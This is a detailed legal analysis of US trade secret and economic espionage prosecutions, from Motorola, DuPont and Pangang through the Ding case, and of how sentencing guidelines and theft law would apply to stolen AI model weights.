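Her storage devices also held Chinese military papers, including specifications for battlefield mobile systems. A manager at Sun Kaisens had emailed her a draft that he planned to discuss with a research institute under the military's supervision. He had asked her to review documents and tell him how much she could help.

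In *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, Judge Castillo tried the case without a jury. In 2012 he convicted Jin of three counts of trade secret theft and acquitted her of three counts of economic espionage over the same documents. He accepted the broad reading of "benefit" but found the evidence insufficient, because nobody had asked her to take the documents and prosecutors had not proved that she would give them to Sun Kaisens, let alone to the government. She seems to have wanted them to refresh her memory before starting a new job.

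The other gap was that the Chinese military papers described systems more advanced than iDEN and mostly incompatible with it. Prosecutors pointed to three brief references to channel widths on which iDEN could in theory operate. Castillo answered that a better, publicly available standard could use the same channels, so the army had no evident reason to want Motorola's.

A thief who wrongly believes that a foreign army wants her files can still be guilty, so the fact that the army did not need the system did not by itself clear Jin. But she was an expert who had read the army's requirements, and it is hard to believe she expected it to benefit from a system it had no use for. Prosecutors in an AI case would usually have less trouble on this point, because the Chinese government openly wants the technology.

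Jin appealed her theft convictions, arguing that iDEN was nearly obsolete, so losing the documents could not have hurt Motorola. Judge Posner (2013) rejected this argument for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Jin*. In 2007 the system still had about 20 million users in 22 countries, and Motorola's customers included the Israeli and South Korean armed forces. Once Motorola discovered the theft, it would have had to warn its customers that the Chinese government might use the documents to break into their networks. The danger of foreign spying therefore helped prove the ordinary property crime, because it would have harmed the company.

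Posner also explained that the trial judge believed Jin was guilty of economic espionage, but not beyond a reasonable doubt. Sentencing has a lower standard of proof, so the judge raised her recommended sentence despite the acquittal, on the ground that she had intended to benefit a foreign government. The judge then gave her 48 months, well below the recommendation, largely because of her poor health. The U.S. Sentencing Commission restricted this use of acquitted conduct in 2024.

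### Titanium dioxide: a state-owned customer

The case with the best-documented link to a state involved titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and the filling of Oreo cookies. DuPont had the most competitive process for making it. In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy the process, but DuPont wanted $75 million for a license.

At a 1991 banquet, senior Chinese officials thanked Walter Liew, a California engineer, for bringing key technologies to China. The secretary general of the State Council gave him directives about what else he could contribute. Liew later received a list of tasks that named the type of process DuPont used as one of the more important projects. He hired two retired DuPont engineers and offered the technology to Pangang, a state-owned steel group, which signed contracts for $6.18 million in 2005 and $17.8 million in 2009.

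In *United States v. Liew*, the government's request came years before the sale, and the buyer was state-owned. A jury convicted Liew in 2014 of conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage, as well as theft of trade secrets and several other crimes. Judge Owens (2017), writing for the Ninth Circuit, upheld the Economic Espionage Act convictions.

However, the court threw out Liew's convictions for witness tampering and conspiracy to obstruct justice, set aside his fifteen-year sentence and sent the case back. It also ordered the trial judge to examine the FBI's rough notes of interviews with one of the retired engineers, who had killed himself shortly before he was due to plead guilty. Liew could still have won a new trial if the notes would have helped the defense enough to affect the verdict.

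Owens described economic espionage more narrowly than *Chung* had. Quoting a 1998 decision from another appeals court, he wrote that Congress designed the offense for "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity." A defense lawyer can use that sentence to argue that a self-interested thief without government backing should be charged under the trade secret theft statute instead. But the sentence appears in the opinion's background section, and Liew's challenge to the evidence concerned whether DuPont's technology was still secret. *Chung* is the stronger authority because it decided the question of intent directly.

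Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012. According to Ritti (2026), in *US espionage prosecution of China’s Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures*, this was the first American indictment of its kind against a Chinese state-owned enterprise. The evidence of what the companies knew seemed strong. In 2009, two consulting firms that Pangang had hired reported that the technology came from DuPont and advised the group to consult a lawyer.

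It took fourteen years to get the Pangang companies in front of a jury. For several years prosecutors could not validly serve a summons, because the companies had no office in the United States and the trial court ruled that serving an American affiliate was not enough. Sidley explains that this problem helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. The companies then claimed the immunity of a foreign state. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim under the immunity statute in 2021, partly because the companies had relied on the indictment and offered no evidence of their own, Courthouse News reported. The companies tried again under older judge-made law. In April 2025 the court ruled that state ownership and control do not by themselves give a corporation immunity, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says Group of Chinese Companies Indicted for Trade Secret Theft* (2025).

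The Pangang trial began on July 7, 2026. On July 13 the Justice Department dismissed all charges "with prejudice", so it can never bring them again. The Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026) reports that former prosecutors called such a step exceptionally rare, since the government normally finds a fatal weakness long before opening statements. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026) reports that Ryan, a lawyer at the firm, called the decision "highly unusual" and also commented on a late disclosure by the government. The department gave no reason for the dismissal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was the evidence, the disclosure or diplomacy.

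The immunity rulings matter more than the dismissal for a future AI case. In the Ninth Circuit, where most large American AI developers are based, a Chinese laboratory that bought a stolen model could not avoid indictment merely because the state owns it. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the laboratory knew, using witnesses and records that may be in China.

Prosecutors failed to convict Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker with state backing. They accused it of obtaining designs from the American company Micron through a Taiwanese partner. The partner pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, but Fujian Jinhua went to trial. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, sitting without a jury, found that the government had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). The Commerce Department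 had blacklisted the company as a national security threat more than five years earlier, a kind of restriction that officials can impose without proving theft in court.

### A talent program and an intelligence officer

Two cases from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Tennessee and other states, show the range of links to a foreign government that juries have accepted. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola and later at Eastman Chemical, copied formulas for drink-can linings and planned to make the linings in China with a local company. She applied to Thousand Talents, one of the Chinese government's talent programs, and her partner obtained government grants for the venture.

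A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. The appeals court upheld the convictions two years later but ordered a new sentencing. Of the defendants here, You most resembles Ding, because she wanted to run a business and wanted the state to help pay for it. But she sought that support while she was collecting the formulas, whereas Ding prepared his application about seven months after the last charged upload.

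No such inference was needed in the case of Xu Yanjun, because he was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. He invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk in China and then asked him for information about the company's composite fan blades for jet engines. By then, the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. A jury convicted Xu of conspiracy and attempt, the judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed in 2024. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange that November.

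Prosecutors can prove whom an intelligence officer is working for by showing who employs him. But Xu was in custody only because he had traveled to a country willing to extradite him, and a hacker can avoid that risk by copying a model's weights from an office in Beijing.

### Sensitive technology, ordinary theft charges

Prosecutors often don't allege that a foreign government was involved, even when the technology is sensitive or the thief is on his way abroad. The cases closest to AI involve self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning to interpret sensor data.

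Between 2018 and 2023, prosecutors charged three former engineers from Apple's car project with trade secret theft. Agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China, where he had arranged to work for an electric car start-up. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received 120 days in prison. Jizhong Chen had applied to a Chinese self-driving company. Weibao Wang had taken a job with another Chinese developer and left for China soon after agents searched his home. American prosecutors cannot try him unless he returns. The companies were all private, so theft was the natural charge in all three cases.

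A fourth engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had no foreign employer. He downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving project before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to eighteen months. President Trump pardoned him before he went to prison. Levandowski's sentence was longer than Ding's, which suggests that a purely commercial theft by a well-known American executive can be punished at least as severely as one with a Chinese connection.

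Prosecutors brought broader charges against Haoyang Yu but had less success. Yu designed microchips for Analog Devices in Massachusetts, including some of a type with defense and aerospace uses, and set up his own chip business on the side. Prosecutors charged him with many offenses, including export violations. In 2022 a jury convicted him of possessing one stolen chip design and acquitted him of nearly everything else, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

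The case of Peter Williams is the hardest to fit into the usual categories. Williams, an Australian citizen, ran a division of the defense contractor L3Harris that developed hacking tools for the American government and a few close allies. Over about three years, he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker that openly advertised the Russian government as one of its customers. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison in February 2026. The Treasury also sanctioned the broker.

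On those facts a charge of economic espionage looks possible, since knowledge of the foreign benefit is enough. Prosecutors have not explained why they did not use it. One likely reason is that a guilty plea to theft was available, which spared them a public trial about secret hacking tools and the need to prove who the broker's customers were. The theft conviction still brought a sentence several times longer than Ding's, so prosecutors who can show large losses may not need the espionage charge to obtain a long prison term.

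The Williams case is also the closest precedent for the theft of a dangerous AI model. Williams sold working software that the buyer could use immediately, and the main harm was what a hostile state might do with it. Prosecutors nevertheless described the software in court as property stolen from a company.

### Suits between AI developers

When an engineer moves from one American AI developer to another, the old employer usually sues and no prosecutor gets involved. The model for these disputes is Waymo's suit against Uber over the files that Levandowski took. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. The judge had already referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who brought a criminal case in 2019.

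Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the best-known recent suits. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its chatbot Grok before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within days Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that kept Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material. A trade secret owner can get such an order much faster than a prosecutor can get a conviction.

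A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to hire away xAI's staff to get its secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file another. In her view, xAI had described what some departing employees did, but not any misconduct by OpenAI, such as asking them to take files or using what they took.

In the criminal cases too, copying is much easier to prove than what the recipient wanted or knew. A civil plaintiff can at least demand the competitor's internal records, if the complaint isn't dismissed first.

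### How many cases, and against whom?

Most prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act are for trade secret theft. Economic espionage charges are rare, partly because prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division to bring them. The acquittals of Jin, Fujian Jinhua and Ding therefore came in cases that senior officials had already judged strong enough to try.

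The most widely cited figures come from Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), he studied 136 cases from federal court records in which prosecutors charged 187 individuals under either section between 1997 and 2015. He estimated the defendants' ethnic background from their names. People with Chinese names made up about 17 percent of defendants before 2009 and 52 percent from 2009 onward.

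Kim also found that about one in five defendants with Asian names was never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate among defendants with Western names. Convicted defendants with Asian names received sentences about twice as long, on average, as those with Western names. Kim read the first result as a sign that prosecutors were charging innocent people of Asian descent, and the second as a sign that courts punished guilty defendants of Asian descent more harshly.

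Kim's figures establish a large change in who was charged, which is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. His conclusions about guilt and punishment are less secure. A name is only a rough guide to ancestry, and a dismissal does not show that a defendant was innocent, as the unexplained end of the Pangang case illustrates. Longer sentences may reflect larger losses or proof of a foreign beneficiary, which raises the recommended punishment, and Kim's averages do not separate these from bias. The Chinese government was also running recruitment programs and intelligence operations aimed at American technology, so the rise after 2009 may reflect investigators looking where they expected to find thefts. This could explain many of the charges and still leave room for unfairness, because investigators who expect to find spies among Chinese scientists may read innocent behavior as suspicious.

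The argument intensified during the China Initiative, a Justice Department program launched in 2018 to prioritize Chinese economic espionage and other security offenses. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of the program's cases, mainly from department announcements and court records. The magazine found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding, and several of those prosecutions failed.

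About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. The rate is low partly because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so it doesn't fairly measure how often prosecutors were wrong. A stronger criticism is that only a small share of the cases were about stolen secrets, even though the program's stated purpose was to fight economic espionage.

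The department ended the initiative in February 2022 and moved its work into a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Matthew Olsen, who announced the change, said his review had found no decisions based on bias, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression. An internal review of charging decisions can rule out open prejudice but cannot easily detect the effect of choosing in advance whom to investigate.

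A researcher would need to know about people who copied files and were never charged to settle the question, but companies rarely publish such incidents. Ding's case doesn't settle it, even though Chhabria had doubts about why prosecutors pursued it.

Undetected or unprosecuted thefts are missing from the record, which limits what we can learn from it about AI. Nearly all the defendants were insiders or people who had recruited insiders, because an employer can search an employee's account and the FBI can search the employee's home. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights over a network, there might be no defendant within reach, and the developer might never learn of the theft. The cases are good evidence of how courts treat engineers accused of taking documents, but they don't show how often models are stolen or by whom.

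## How is the harm measured when a thief is sentenced?

A federal judge measures the harm from a trade secret theft mainly in dollars, based on how much the owner lost or the thief intended the owner to lose. This works reasonably well when a competitor uses a stolen process to take the owner's customers, but it worked badly in the case of Ding, who copied valuable documents and never built anything with them. The sentencing guidelines recommended at most six months in prison, and Judge Chhabria gave him nearly twice that.

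### From a theft to a range of months

The guidelines assign each crime a number called the offense level. The judge starts from a base level, adds or subtracts levels for the facts of the case, and then uses the total and the defendant's criminal record to find the sentencing range in a table. For a first offender, the range is zero to six months at level 8 or lower, 15 to 21 months at level 14, and 63 to 78 months at level 26. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, so a judge can go above or below the range but has to calculate it first.

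Courts sentence trade secret theft and economic espionage under the same guideline, § 2B1.1, as embezzlement, fraud and forgery. The US Sentencing Commission's *2025 Guidelines Manual Annotated* (2025) lists § 2B1.1 under "Basic Economic Offenses" and puts the guidelines for espionage and export violations in a separate part on national defense. A legal analysis on JD Supra suggests that the Commission chose § 2B1.1 over the guideline for copyright infringement because it saw trade secret theft and economic espionage as primarily about stolen property.

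The base level for either crime is 6, and the judge adds levels for the loss. Under the table that applied when Chhabria sentenced Ding, a loss of $6,500 or less added nothing, a loss above $9.5 million added 20 levels, and a loss above $550 million added 30, the maximum. On November 1, 2026, the US Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised those thresholds to $9,000, $15 million and $750 million to account for inflation since 2014.

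Under the change, a $10 million theft adds 18 offense levels instead of 20, which lowers a first offender's sentencing range from 63–78 months to 51–63 months if no other adjustments apply. The law firm Steptoe (2026) expects lower sentences in many financial cases and notes that the Commission left more ambitious reforms for later.

The US Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) relies on loss as a measure of both the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's culpability. The number of charges matters much less. If a thief takes seven secrets in one scheme, the judge adds up the loss from all seven and looks up the total once in the manual's loss table.

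Some increases in the offense level do not depend on money. A thief who knew or intended that a trade secret would leave the United States gets two more levels. If he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, he gets four more instead. If the resulting level is below 14, the judge raises it to 14. Before the US Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 771* took effect in 2013, a foreign government's benefit added only two levels, and sending the secret abroad added none.

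The judge can also add two levels if the thief abused a position of trust or used a special skill. Most first offenders get two levels off.

### Actual and intended loss

"Loss" means the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm that resulted from the crime and the thief could reasonably have foreseen. Intended loss is the financial harm the thief "purposely sought to inflict", even if the plan could never have worked. Financial harm must be monetary or easy to measure in money, which excludes damage to a company's reputation.

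A jury can convict a thief who merely knew that the theft would harm the owner, but to add offense levels for intended loss, the judge must find that the thief wanted the owner to lose money. An engineer may know that her new company will compete with her old one and still care only about her own profits.

The difference between actual and intended loss mattered in the case of Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline who took secret documents for a company she had founded with Tao Li and others. Xue and Li both pleaded guilty to conspiracy. According to the appeals court's opinion, which FindLaw publishes, nobody disputed that GlaxoSmithKline had suffered no actual monetary loss, so the prosecutors argued that the defendants had intended to cause one. In 2022 the Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's finding that the prosecutors had not proved any intended loss.

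A defendant who pleads guilty can agree on a loss figure with prosecutors. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for one count of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice. His plea agreement put the intended loss above $3.5 million, the threshold at which the old table added 18 levels, so no one had to prove in court what the technology was worth to a foreign military.

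### Ding's sentence

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They calculated a sentencing range of zero to six months, arguing that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show Ding had meant to cause a loss. They also reminded Chhabria of his finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going.

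Ding's incompetence was a weaker argument than it sounds, because intended loss includes harm a defendant wanted to cause, even if it was unlikely or impossible. The better argument was about his purpose, since the evidence showed that he wanted Zhisuan to make money in China, but there is little sign that he wanted Google to lose money.

According to unconfirmed press reports, prosecutors asked for 70 months. For a first offender, that would fall within the recommended range for level 26, 20 levels above the base. A loss of more than $9.5 million would have been enough to add those 20 levels. Without a loss in the millions, prosecutors would have needed to persuade Chhabria to go far above the recommended range.

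On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit, he said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. He must have counted little or no loss, because a first offender's range rises above that at offense level 9. He also could not easily have added the four levels for benefit to a foreign government, because he had just acquitted Ding of economic espionage and the Sentencing Commission has restricted the use of acquitted conduct since 2024.

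The judge exceeded the range because of Ding's behavior. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint, and said, "He knew very well what he was doing. He hurt people along the way." Less than two weeks earlier, he had described Ding's conduct as disorganized and feeble. Both descriptions can be true if the copying was systematic and the business was feeble. The loss table doesn't account for Ding disguising his uploads for almost a year or later lying to Google about them.

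The court may have deliberately kept Ding's sentence one day short of a year because he is a permanent resident, not a citizen. Under immigration law, a theft offense with a sentence of at least one year can count as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. He may still face deportation on other grounds.

Reports of the fine disagree. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Business Today probably added a zero. A guideline range of zero to six months means an offense level of 8 or below, and the highest fine the Commission recommended at level 8 was $20,000. Chhabria could have exceeded the recommended fine, as he did the recommended prison term, so only his written judgment can confirm the amount.

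The reported restitution figures are easier to reconcile. Miller reports nearly $190,000 and NDTV Profit reports more than $189,000, so the amount must be between $189,000 and $190,000.

Restitution and loss follow different rules, so Ding could owe Google this much even if Google had lost little or nothing. A judge can order a thief to reimburse the victim's expenses for taking part in the criminal investigation and the trial, but the Commission excludes from loss any costs that a victim incurs mainly to help the government. If Google's expenses were of this kind, which seems likely, Chhabria could order Ding to pay them without adding any levels for loss.

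### The same theft under other guidelines

The table below covers the case of an engineer with no criminal record who copies a valuable file and sends it to a laboratory abroad. Prosecutors can prove this but not that her employer lost money. The last column shows the loss they would have to prove in an ordinary theft case to reach at least the same level, under the loss table in force since November 2026.

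| Offense | Offense level | Recommended prison term | Loss needed in an ordinary theft case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft, no loss (§ 2B1.1) | 8 | 0–6 months | None |
| Trade secret theft meant to benefit a foreign government, no loss (§ 2B1.1) | 14 | 15–21 months | More than $55,000 |
| Export in breach of national security controls (§ 2M5.1) | 26 | 63–78 months | More than $5 million |
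| Passing defense information to a foreign government (§ 2M3.1) | 37, or 42 if top secret | 210–262 months, or 360 months to life if top secret | More than $750 million; no loss is large enough to match top secret |

These figures leave out the first offender's reduction, any credit for a guilty plea and any increase for abuse of trust. The statutory maximum also limits the sentence, so even a loss of $750 million could not bring more than ten years in prison on a single count of trade secret theft. The table's entries for each law apply only if that law covers the file, which is far from certain for the last two.

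The largest relative jump is between the second and third offenses. Someone who steals for a foreign government but causes no provable loss faces less than two years, while a manufacturer who ships its own controlled product to an ordinary foreign customer without a license faces more than five. The Commission bases the offense level for an export violation mainly on the kind of control evaded, so prosecutors do not have to establish the product's value.

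Harm is also easier to establish in an espionage case. In an older edition of the guidelines that Justia reproduces, the Commission explains that the levels generally depend on how the information is classified, which reflects its importance to national security. Judges could set a lower level when disclosure was likely to cause little or no harm. The starting level therefore already accounts for harm, and the defendant has to argue for a reduction. Prosecutors in a theft case start from a low level and must prove a loss to raise it.

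With the two-level reduction for a first offender and no other adjustments, theft meant to benefit a foreign government carries 10 to 16 months. Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under 12 months, which is within that range. If the government won an appeal restoring the economic espionage convictions, Ding would have a much more serious criminal record but might not spend much longer in prison unless prosecutors could also prove a loss.

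### A valuable copy and no lost sale

Suppose an engineer gives the weights of an unreleased model to a foreign military laboratory. The laboratory runs the model on its own computers, tells nobody and never sells access to it. The developer still has its weights, releases the model on schedule and earns as much as it expected.

There is no actual loss, because no customer has left. There may be no intended loss either, since the engineer wanted to help the laboratory, not to hurt her employer's business. The laboratory may have gained something worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a judge can use the gain in place of the loss only if there was some loss and nobody can reasonably determine how much. The military danger does not count, because it falls on the country and is not a financial loss to the developer. The resulting sentencing range is 15 to 21 months if prosecutors prove that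 she meant to benefit a foreign government, and zero to six months if they do not.

Congress counted savings on research when it set the maximum fine for organizations that receive a stolen secret, but those savings do not automatically increase the thief's prison term.

Another rule could help prosecutors if the theft substantially endangers the financial security of a company that is publicly traded or has at least 1,000 employees. The judge then adds four levels and, if the total is still below 24, raises it to 24. The US Sentencing Commission's manual lists a substantial fall in the value of the company's assets or shares as one sign of such danger. The rule might apply to a developer whose business depends on one model, but it is unlikely to apply to Google.

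A hacker convicted under the federal computer crime law can also receive an increase if the computer helped operate critical infrastructure, which the Commission defines as systems vital to matters such as national defense or economic security. Its examples include telecommunications and banking but not AI laboratories, so a prosecutor would have to argue that a developer's computers qualify.

Until November 2025, the guideline also had a note suggesting a higher sentence when the loss understated the seriousness of the crime, for instance because the crime caused substantial non-monetary harm. The Commission then removed such adjustments from the entire manual to simplify sentencing. A judge can still exceed the range under the general sentencing statute, as Chhabria did, but how far depends heavily on the judge.

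### What are stolen weights worth?

A prosecutor who wants a long sentence for the theft of model weights would try to put a price on them. The judge needs only a reasonable estimate of the loss. For trade secrets, the Sentencing Commission says this estimate can be based on the cost of developing the information or on how much the crime reduced its value.

Development cost is the easiest figure to obtain because the developer can add up what it spent on computing time, salaries and data for the model. If the total is $400 million, the judge adds 28 levels and reaches offense level 34, which carries a sentencing range of 151 to 188 months. That range is above the ten-year maximum for one count of theft. The same engineer would face at most six months if the judge found no loss.

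The developer spent the $400 million on a model that it still has and can still sell, so it has not lost that sum. The Seventh Circuit rejected a similar calculation in *United States v. Pu* (2016), which concerned files copied from trading firms. The trial judge had set the intended loss at about $12 million, based on development costs, but the evidence did not show that the defendant intended a loss of that size. Development cost may be a fair estimate when a thief destroys a secret's value, for example by publishing the weights, but it is a poor estimate when he makes one private copy.

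The total is also easy to inflate. Developers use the same chips and research for several models, and they run many experiments that fail. An accountant could get a much higher total by charging all of this to the stolen model than by counting only the final training run. Cost doesn't track danger either, because a small model trained cheaply on biological data could be more useful to a weapons program than an expensive general chatbot.

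A prosecutor could instead ask what a willing buyer would have paid for a license. This works when the owner has named a price, as DuPont did for its titanium dioxide process, because the thief's customer then gets something the owner was prepared to sell. But a developer that sells access to a model through its own servers, and never hands over the weights, has no such price. If it would have refused to license the weights to a foreign military laboratory at any price, it did not lose a license fee when the laboratory stole them.

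The price of the weights would also fall quickly. If a competitor released equally capable weights for free six months later, a buyer would have paid for only six months of advantage. A judge would have to decide whether to value the weights using only what was known on the day of the theft or to take the later release into account.

The most realistic method is to value the lead the developer lost. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its closest rival and earns an extra $50 million a month because of it. If the theft lets the rival catch up three months sooner, the loss is $150 million. This method comes closest to measuring what developers fear, and it gives a low figure if the thief never manages to use the weights.

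The three months are hard to prove. The rival may lack the chips to run the model for many customers, or it may have been about to catch up anyway. If it sells only in countries where the developer has no business, the developer loses no sales even if the rival becomes much stronger. In a case like Ding's, where the start-up never built a product, the estimate would probably be at or near zero. And if the stolen model shortened another country's lead in military AI, the effect would not appear in the developer's accounts.

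## Does trade secret law cover the theft of a model's weights?

Trade secret law almost certainly covers model weights that a developer keeps private, but prosecutors don't seem to have tested this in court. As of mid-November 2026, no one was publicly known to have been charged with stealing weights from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of weights from its systems either. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because developers that notice one have reasons not to disclose it.

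The best-known losses of model weights were leaks by outsiders the developer had trusted. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he took weights or source code. The charge against him carries at most five years in prison, so it is neither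 theft of trade secrets nor economic espionage.

### Are numbers protectable information?

The statutory definition of a trade secret lists programs and codes, and a weights file fits it at least as well as Google's chip documents did. Tishler writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026) that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the legal criteria, as compiled software has for years. According to *Common questions on AI and trade secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, secrecy suits weights better than patents do, mainly because weights are so easy to keep secret.

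The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that copyright and trade secret law both protect weights poorly, leaving contracts as the last real defense. This is a strong argument about copyright, because American copyright protects the work of human authors and a training program sets the numbers in a model. But trade secret law has no authorship requirement, and a contract does not bind a hacker who never signed it.

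Theft of weights may be easier to prove in court than theft of documents. Ding's jurors had to consider 105 files one by one, whereas a prosecutor in a weights case can point to a single file. Training normally starts from random numbers, so models that two companies train independently won't have matching weights. If a suspect's weights closely match the developer's, he almost certainly copied them, even if he has since trained them further. But investigators need the suspect's file to compare the two, and it may be on a server abroad.

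A developer that starts from someone else's published weights can protect only what it adds to them.

### Secrecy when many people have access

More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents that Ding copied, and the jury still convicted him. A developer can usually restrict access to its weights much more tightly. Thousands of employees may need to use an unreleased model, but they can use it through an internal website while only a small team can copy the file. Prosecutors would look for encryption, records of who opened the file, a rule that two people must approve a transfer, and limits on how much data can leave the network.

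A developer can store weights on a cloud provider's machines without forfeiting protection, as long as the provider has agreed to keep them secret and the developer controls who can reach them. Lawyers quoted by Israel Desks (2025) say courts are adapting the standard to cloud collaboration and shared research environments. In *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, Vinti and Choy (2026) warn that a company can lose its secrets by entering them into an outside AI tool. That danger is greater for training code and research notes than for weights, which are too large to paste into a chatbot.

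How strict the precautions must be depends partly on the secret's value. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a civil case about drawings of printing press parts, Judge Posner judged whether precautions were reasonable by weighing their cost against their benefit. On that approach, a court could expect more from the developer of a frontier model than from a small manufacturer. It would not expect the developer to defeat every attack, because a foreign intelligence service can break through good defenses, and if the law required perfect ones, no stolen file could be a trade secret.

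### Value that comes from secrecy

Ding's lawyers compared each document to one piece of a puzzle. That argument would be harder to make about weights, which are much closer to a finished product. A prosecutor can show that customers pay for access to the model and that rivals spend large sums trying to match it. The prosecutor does not have to put a dollar value on the weights until sentencing.

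It is less clear whether trade secret law covers older models. If another company has released an equally capable model for free, the stolen weights are still secret, but their secrecy may no longer be worth much. AI could also weaken trade secret protection in general. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), expects it to broaden the range of information that courts consider too easy to obtain to qualify as a trade secret.

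When a developer decides a model is too dangerous to release, the weights still have at least potential economic value, but the crime of trade secret theft also requires a link to a product or service in commerce. If the developer uses the model internally to write code for its products, the wording that Congress adopted in 2012 probably covers it. If the developer has only tested the model and put it in storage, prosecutors would have to connect it to something else the company sells. The crime of economic espionage doesn't require this link, so thieves working for a foreign government could not use its absence as a defense.

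### What happens after a leak

A thief cannot escape a charge by publishing the weights afterwards, because they were secret when he took them. But once the weights are generally known among people who could profit from them, they are no longer a trade secret, so downloading them is not trade secret theft.

A short leak may not end trade secret protection. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered a program for unlocking DVDs that had spread across the internet. The judges wrote that posting a secret online does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure or brief enough, but this program had spread too widely. A developer that gets its weights removed from one website within an hour might therefore keep its protection, but it probably would not once thousands of people were sharing them over a file-sharing network, as happened with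 Llama.

### Thefts abroad and other possible charges

Under the U.S. Code's *Applicability to conduct outside the United States*, both trade secret crimes apply to a foreigner acting abroad only if someone commits an act in furtherance of the offense in the United States. Rowe (2019) describes the criminal law's reach abroad as apparently settled. A foreign hacker abroad who copies weights from a server in Oregon should meet this condition, because part of the theft takes place on the server. He does not meet it if he copies them from the same developer's data center in Norway and nobody does anything in the United States. This is true even if the developer is American, because the law's reach depends on where the acts happened and who committed them.

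Courts have had to decide separately whether trade secret owners can sue over conduct abroad. Clifner (2026) sets out an argument that the text of the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires courts to allow such suits, even if Congress did not intend it. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit allowed such a claim against a Chinese radio maker that had marketed its products at American trade shows.

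The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could fill the gap in the Norwegian example. It forbids entering a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it, and it covers computers abroad that affect American commerce. The information need not be secret or valuable, although a value above $5,000 is one factor that raises the maximum prison sentence from one year to five.

A charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act works better against hackers than against employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to open a file does not violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights could therefore copy them for a competitor without violating the Act.

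Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain property by deception. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is property for this purpose. An employee who promises to protect the weights and secretly sends them to a competitor could therefore be guilty of wire fraud, and so could a hacker who tricks an administrator into revealing a password. It is less clear whether wire fraud covers a hacker who exploits a software flaw, because he may not have deceived anyone.

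| Charge | Must the weights be a trade secret? | Maximum prison term per count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
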